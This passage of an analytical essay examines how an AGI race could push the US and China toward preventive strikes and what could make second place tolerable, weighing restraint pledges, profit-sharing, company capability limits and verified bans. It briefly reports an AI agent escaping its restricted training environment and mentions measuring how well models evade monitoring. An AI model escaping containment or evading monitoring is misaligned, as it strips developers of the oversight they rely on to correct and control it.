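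- how large and how fast the expected shift in power is;
- how well an attack, or some other preventive measure, would work;
- what it would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including conflict over the demands it would make once it was stronger.

They applied these variables to three scenarios for how the pressure might lead to war. They found the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but thought a state was more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

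A leader that already has AGI may be more likely to attack than a follower, even though the follower has more to lose. The follower may be fighting for its independence, while a leader that loses its monopoly would only go back to having a rival. But the leader would have seen what AGI could do, so it would have less reason to doubt that the follower's version would matter. Its AI might also make the attack more likely to succeed and protect the leader from retaliation.

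Some illustrative numbers show how these advantages could outweigh the smaller loss. Suppose that domination would cost the follower 100 and a nuclear war would cost either side 200. A follower that sees a 20 per cent chance of domination, and expects an attack to remove a quarter of that danger, will accept a 2.5 per cent risk of nuclear war. Suppose losing its monopoly would cost the leader only 30, but it is 80 per cent sure that this will happen if it waits, and an attack would halve the danger. It will accept a 6 per cent risk:

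(0.8 × 0.5 × 30) / 200 = 0.06

If better missile defences halved the damage that it expected in a nuclear war, it would accept 12 per cent.

American restraint towards the Soviet Union is some evidence that a leader might still hold back. But an AGI that made victory look quick and easy would remove the practical reasons for that restraint, leaving only the moral ones. To attack China, an American leader would also have to believe that AGI could neutralise its nuclear warheads.

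According to RAND's work on preventive attack, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and that the first country's advantage will last. The danger is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, because the state that is behind can hope to catch up. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries will take decades to make full use of AI, neither the leader nor the follower should expect the sudden shift in power that makes preventive war attractive.

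The RAND researchers also recommend spreading data centres out, strengthening them and building spare capacity, so an attack would achieve less. This conflicts with MAIM, which works only if each side can disable the other's projects. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to succeed might instead build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and avoid the highest level of security so rivals could see what was happening inside. Stronger data centres would make an attack less tempting but would also remove a frightened follower's less violent options.

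### Beliefs and the danger of exaggeration

Mueller thinks political leaders' beliefs matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress towards AGI. On his account, the race would lead to war only if leaders became frightened, overconfident or angry enough to consider using force, and then decided that it was a good idea despite its risks. Even if AI could never disarm a nuclear power, a follower might attack if it feared that its rival's AI was about to disarm it.

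Chinese leaders may not believe that losing the race would justify an attack. Mueller suggests that they might prefer to let American companies build AGI first and then copy it, in which case stopping those companies would be counterproductive. They might also doubt that the American government could control or use an AGI that a private company had built. In 2026, Mazarr saw no sign that either country was thinking about preventive attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and unevenly across different fields, which should make it hard to identify a moment when a state had to strike.

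RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they cannot measure. The second effect probably dominates while the danger seems remote, but a government that suddenly learned of a breakthrough might not stay patient.

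A little experimental evidence suggests that beliefs drive the choice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to a scenario involving AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country a lasting edge favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Participants did not face real retaliation, so the results are better evidence about the direction of the effect than about what a president would do.

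American analysts have begun to discuss attacks openly. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes recommended that American officials rehearse how and when they might act against a Chinese AGI project. If China made a surprise breakthrough, he thought the government should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres involved. He also wrote that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant and might arrive too gradually to observe.

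OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI hazards, left out most of these qualifications and noted that critics had called the proposal reckless. Chinese officials may well read the report itself more carefully. But if they concluded that Washington was preparing to attack, they would have a reason to hide and protect their AI projects, which would make the projects harder to monitor and more alarming.

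Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a dilemma for people who advise governments about AI. Telling leaders how powerful AGI might be helps them prepare for it, but according to RAND's analysis it also makes them more likely to consider attacking a rival's programme. Keeping leaders ignorant would not solve the problem, because a government that learned of the danger late would have fewer alternatives to force.

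Exaggeration is easier to avoid than honest warning. Delaney's figures show how much exaggeration could matter if it changed only how likely China is to expect ruin from an American superintelligence.

| Chance that China expects to become almost powerless | China attacks effectively and the United States backs down | China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down |
|---|---|---|
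| 70% | 25% | 17% |
| 40% | 14% | 10% |
| 10% | 4% | 2% |

A China that trusted its nuclear arsenal would be close to the bottom row. Fearon argues similarly that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the United States has less reason to take extreme measures to stop China from getting it first. Commentators who say that AI will soon make submarines visible or missile defences perfect may therefore make an attack more likely if they are wrong.

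If they are right, a follower needs the warning, and how much time it then has is crucial. Pimpale estimated that a leader with a large advantage in AI would need two to five years to overcome a small nuclear arsenal. A Chinese government that believed this could use the time to add launchers, improve its decoys and set up a second way of ordering retaliation, all of which would be safer than attacking the United States. If it believed it had only a few months, it could not build much, and sabotage might be one of its few remaining options.

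## What could make second place in AI tolerable?

A follower has less reason to sabotage its rival's AI if it expects to be safe after losing the race. Several proposals aim to provide that safety. They differ in what the follower would have after the race and in whether the leader could take it back.

A small nuclear arsenal protects a follower whatever the leader promises, whereas most proposals for making second place in AI tolerable depend on the leader keeping its word. Ukraine's experience shows the risk of relying on a promise. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its independence and borders. Moscow had kept the launch codes, so Ukraine may never have had a working deterrent to give up. But it could not make Russia keep its promise, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full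 invasion in 2022.

### Could the leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They see two main difficulties. First, a penalty that looks severe today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. Second, intentions change, because new leaders take office and dominance may tempt even the present ones. If every American presidential election had a 10 per cent chance of producing a government willing to end China's independence, the chance of at least one such government in five elections would be 41 per cent.

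States often try to make promises believable with costly signals, which are actions a government would take only if it meant what it said. Patell and Guest use a simple model to show why this is hard in an AI race. The leader chooses a signal, and the follower then decides whether to attack before the leader becomes dominant. Suppose the leader would lose 20 in a preventive war, and domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. To avoid the war, a restrained leader would spend up to 20 on a signal. An aggressive leader would spend up to 120, because it would also gain the chance to dominate. Spending a lot on a signal up front is therefore no evidence of good intentions.

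A penalty that the leader incurs only if it breaks its promise is better in principle. In this example, a penalty above 100 would restrain even an aggressive leader, so the follower would not need to know whether the leader was aggressive. In ordinary diplomacy, the penalty is mostly a loss of reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the country benefited, and other governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them.

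They therefore consider a material penalty, in which the United States would deposit something valuable with a third party. It might keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to recover them by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. Deciding how large the deposit should be is harder. A trillion dollars is about 3 per cent of a $30 trillion economy, but only 0.3 per cent if AI makes the economy ten times larger. The deposit also would not physically protect the rival, which has to hope that the United States would be deterred by the prospect of losing it.

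Patell and Guest's most ambitious idea is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make it impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival. American AI could be made unable to design the necessary weapons, or made to refuse whoever asked. This would be much stronger than a pledge, because a later government could not simply change its mind. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that people turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. If the guarantee did work, it could also lock a badly chosen principle into every later system.

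More modest measures are available now. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI models should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, or give Congress more control over the use of force. A later administration or Congress could undo most of this. A law on the use of force might also fail to cover an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and be over in hours. For example, a 2014 bill that Congress never passed would have required presidents to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, but defined these as combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week.

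### When is partial reassurance enough?

Patell and Guest accept that these measures would probably not reassure a follower that was certain the United States would be both dominant and hostile. But they think real governments will be much less certain. Chinese leaders might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy China's independence.

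Suppose that the follower would lose 100 if it were dominated and 20 if it fought a preventive war. It will attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 per cent.

| Chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage | Chance that it would use it to dominate | Chance of domination | Follower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 80% | Attack |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | Attack |
| 30% | 80% | 24% | Attack |
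| 30% | 60% | 18% | Wait |

If the follower is sure that the leader will gain the advantage, reassurance has to lower its estimate of the chance that the leader has hostile intentions from 80 per cent to below 20. If it sees only a 30 per cent chance of the leader gaining the advantage, lowering that estimate to 60 per cent is enough. The reassurance may not have to last for ever, because the follower might expect to catch up in a few years.

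This is a good argument that restraint could prevent a war. It is less comforting for the follower, which in the last row still has an 18 per cent chance of losing its independence and has decided against a preventive attack, the one thing that might have stopped that. Patell and Guest say openly that their aim is to protect the United States from such an attack. Reassurance makes the follower safer only if the leader really is restrained, so it would be unwise for the follower to neglect its own defences because of promises.

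### Would a share of the prize survive the race?

A follower would also have less to fear if it expected to share in the wealth that AGI created. Tan suggests windfall clauses, which are promises to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. In Tan's model, a large enough share for second place would remove the reason to race, but only if the follower expected to receive it. If a leader promises 45 per cent and the follower thinks the chance of payment is 50 per cent, the promise is worth about 23 per cent. A leader that promised half would have to convince the follower that the chance of default was no more than 10 per cent to make second place worth 45 per cent.

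The follower would have difficulty enforcing a promise to share profits, because it would have to collect from a country that had just become much stronger. If an American company made the promise, American courts might enforce it, but Congress could change the law. Owning shares in the company would not solve the problem, because governments can freeze foreign assets. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Russia did not get the money back despite having the world's largest nuclear arsenal.

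Both sides might gain from a deal in which the follower stopped racing in exchange for a share of the leader's future wealth. But the leader would gain the power to withhold that share at the same time as the wealth. Although a payment made in advance could not be cancelled, the leader can hand over only a small part of what it expects to win before the race ends, so the commitment problem remains.

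Tan's other remedy, liability for anyone who deploys an unsafe AGI, has a similar weakness. In the model, liability equal to the damage to both countries would remove the incentive to deploy too early. Tan acknowledges that nobody could collect it after a disaster that destroyed everything, but argues that it could still deter developers beforehand. That may be true of a company that fears its own government's courts, but it is less clear which court could deter the American or Chinese government.

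Access to the leader's AI is easier to deliver early, but the follower would need a copy of the model on its own chips to be sure of keeping it. Without updates, that copy would fall about 24 index points behind in a year, based on the pace of about 2 points a month in Epoch AI's figures.

The leader would also have good reasons not to hand over a copy. A government with a copy of a model can cheaply remove its safeguards, as Patell and Guest note, and could then use it to develop weapons. For now, open-weight models give followers much of the benefit of having a copy without any agreement, though followers cannot count on the next release.

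### What can the follower do for itself?

A nuclear-armed follower can make its arsenal harder to destroy without the leader's cooperation. Suppose AI lets the leader destroy 99 per cent of the follower's 200 warheads before launch and intercept 90 per cent of the rest. The table shows the effect of different responses, assuming each warhead's fate is independent of the others'.

| Follower's response | Expected arrivals | Chance that at least one gets through |
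|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 18% |
| Double the arsenal to 400 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Hide the 200 better, so that 5% survive instead of 1% | 1 | 63% |
| Do both | 2 | 87% |

Hiding its weapons better helps the follower more than doubling its arsenal would, and it alarms the leader less because it doesn't increase the damage the follower could do by striking first. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce the incentives for a first strike, partly by prioritising weapons that were very likely to survive one. Katzke and Futerman describe the two countries' joint statement as the only formal agreement on strategic stability so far. An AI leader that took the same view would welcome better-protected Chinese submarines and launchers. It would have to give up hope of disarming China, but China would have less reason to launch on a false alarm or attack American data centres.

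Other defences matter to countries with or without nuclear weapons. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, which may change quickly. The name echoes nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the race goes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

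Frelinger and Mueller wrote for the leading country, but a follower has even more reason to prepare for a race it may not win. It would also find the strategy harder to carry out. A follower with enough money could spread out its data centres and keep spare equipment without having the best AI, but it may need an AI nearly as good as the leader's to counter weapons that the leader's AI has designed.

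Mazarr proposes a related strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium". It includes much stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure, and practice at running essential services during partial failures. The United States and China would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Mazarr does not expect the promise to achieve much alone, because the two countries trust each other too little. He relies more on each side keeping enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences.

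His strategy also requires the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. He therefore does not claim that resilience makes a distant second place safe. Stronger networks or better-hidden missiles also would not restore the influence and relative wealth a follower lost to a faster-growing leader.

### Would limits on AI companies reassure a rival state?

The leader could instead agree to limit how far ahead it gets. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to their models' capability and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to loosen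 the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

Altman and Brockman argue that companies need shared rules so that the cautious ones do not fall behind. In September, an AI agent got out of the restricted environment in which OpenAI was training it. OpenAI temporarily halted work on its strongest models in response, which they say hurt the company competitively. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that their proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, and what would happen to one that did not.

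Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as a shared metric. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance every time, its perplexity would be 10. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measurements, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss reflects what a model has learned from predicting text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

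| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Loss would not have reflected the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3. That difference is nearly three times the 8-point gap that Epoch AI found between open-weight and closed models in May 2026, so a company could stay within the limit and still pull far ahead of a follower.

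Kaplan's other objections appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"). A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on loss could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that behaves in ways nobody intended. Alongside loss, he would track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

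Better measurements would make the limits more useful for safety, but a rival government would have other concerns, including whom the limits cover. An agreement among companies would not bind the American armed forces or a secret government project. Chinese officials might not see much difference between the companies and the state anyway. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a sign of American national power.

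A Chinese official would also have to trust auditors whose full evidence the companies might not release. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material. This arrangement sensibly informs the American public while protecting trade secrets, but those secrets may matter most to a rival government.

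The biggest obstacle is that some supporters of slowing down also want the United States to stay ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for speed limits on AI that improves itself and for coordination with China on safety. But he would keep export controls on chips, and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and supports three bills that Amodei backs as ways of restraining China. Under such a policy, the leader slows down because it can do so and still stay ahead.

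A limit that held could help a follower a great deal. If the leader stopped improving while the follower gained 2 index points a month, an 8-point gap would close in four months. But a leader determined to stay ahead would probably lift the limit before then. It would still have its chips and researchers, so it could return to full speed quickly. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks in late November, according to Faisal. That is almost half of the 93-day lag Raschka measured, but a delay at one company does not slow the others.

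Chinese leaders could rely on a limit only if it still applied when China was about to catch up, and a treaty between governments is more likely to achieve that than an agreement among companies. Altman moved in that direction in September, when he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. The United States and China have also taken a first small step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

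### Could states agree not to build superintelligence?

Katzke and Futerman would go further and have states agree not to build superintelligence, with inspections to verify compliance. The follower would not have to trust the leader to use a superintelligence well, because the leader would not have one. The agreement would also reduce the danger of someone losing control of a superintelligence. Neither first nor second place offers much protection from that danger.

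They think inspectors could verify such an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and have few links to the rest of the economy. Arms control has worked best for weapons with these features, but superintelligence may not share them. Companies already train their most advanced models for commercial use, and the next step towards superintelligence might look like another version of the same product.

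The main objection is that a country might cheat without anyone noticing. Patell and Guest say that to trust the agreement, a government would need to know that the AI systems it could see were harmless and that there were no others. To rule out secret data centres, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power throughout a rival's territory. Kaplan's reply to OpenAI suggests that a secret project might also be smaller than inspectors expect. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations each, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

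Faster progress would make cheating easier to hide. If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a secret project, a two-year project would escape detection about 8 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 24), and a six-month project about 53 per cent of the time. Tan expects verification to slow the race while countries are still developing AGI, but to become unstable as they get close, when one country could break out and finish before the others responded. Sharing the benefits of AGI could reduce the temptation to break out, but the country that broke out would also be the one that had to share them.

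Cheating was less dangerous under nuclear arms control than it could be under an AI agreement. Until February 2026, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. If Russia had secretly deployed another 100, the United States could still have retaliated after an attack, so the breach would have changed little. But if one superintelligence could disarm every other country, secretly building one would be enough to defeat an AI agreement. An agreement is therefore hardest to rely on when the dominance argument is true, which is also when states need it most.

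An imperfect agreement could still help a follower, particularly one with a survivable arsenal. If the follower had one, a cheat would have to build a superintelligence in secret and turn it into a way of escaping retaliation, which would take longer and be harder to hide. While the agreement held, the leader would not be pulling further ahead in the open. If the leader later withdrew, the follower would have lost nothing by taking part, as long as it had not let its own defences decline. The follower could also threaten to sabotage any project that broke the agreement, as in MAIM, and the agreement would provide a clearer red line than MAIM has now.

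### How do these compare with a small nuclear arsenal?

| Source of protection | What it gives the follower | Who controls it | How the leader could take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small nuclear arsenal | The ability to retaliate | The follower | By destroying, blocking or intercepting the weapons |
| Promise of restraint | A lower chance of domination | The leader | By changing its mind or its government |
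| Chips held in a third country | A penalty if the leader attacks | The host country | By force |
| Windfall clause | A share of the leader's wealth | The leader | By refusing to pay |
| Use of the leader's data centres | Up-to-date AI | The leader | By closing the account |
| Downloaded model | AI that becomes outdated | The follower | It cannot, but it can withhold new versions |
| Stronger networks and infrastructure | Less damage from an attack | The follower | By developing better attacks |
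| Limits agreed among companies | A slower-growing lead | The leader's companies | By resuming development |
| Verified ban on superintelligence | No superintelligent rival | Both sides | By withdrawing or cheating |

Besides nuclear weapons, the follower fully or partly controls only three of the protections on this list: a downloaded model, its own defences, and its half of a verified ban. These make it harder to hurt or cut off, but none of them lets it do unacceptable damage to a leader that attacks.

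Small arsenals have always depended partly on other countries' promises, however. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped China as well as Britain by limiting missile defences, though neither had signed it. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 and later installed the 44 interceptors that worry Chinese planners. The treaty had made deterrence cheaper, but China had not given up its missiles or the means to build more in exchange, so it could respond.

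A nuclear-armed follower could treat promises about AI in the same way. It could accept limits, inspections and a share of the benefits while still hiding its launchers and keeping more than one way to order retaliation. Countries without nuclear weapons lack that fallback. They can download models, stockpile chips and strengthen their networks, but their independence would still depend on an ally's arsenal or on the leader keeping its word.
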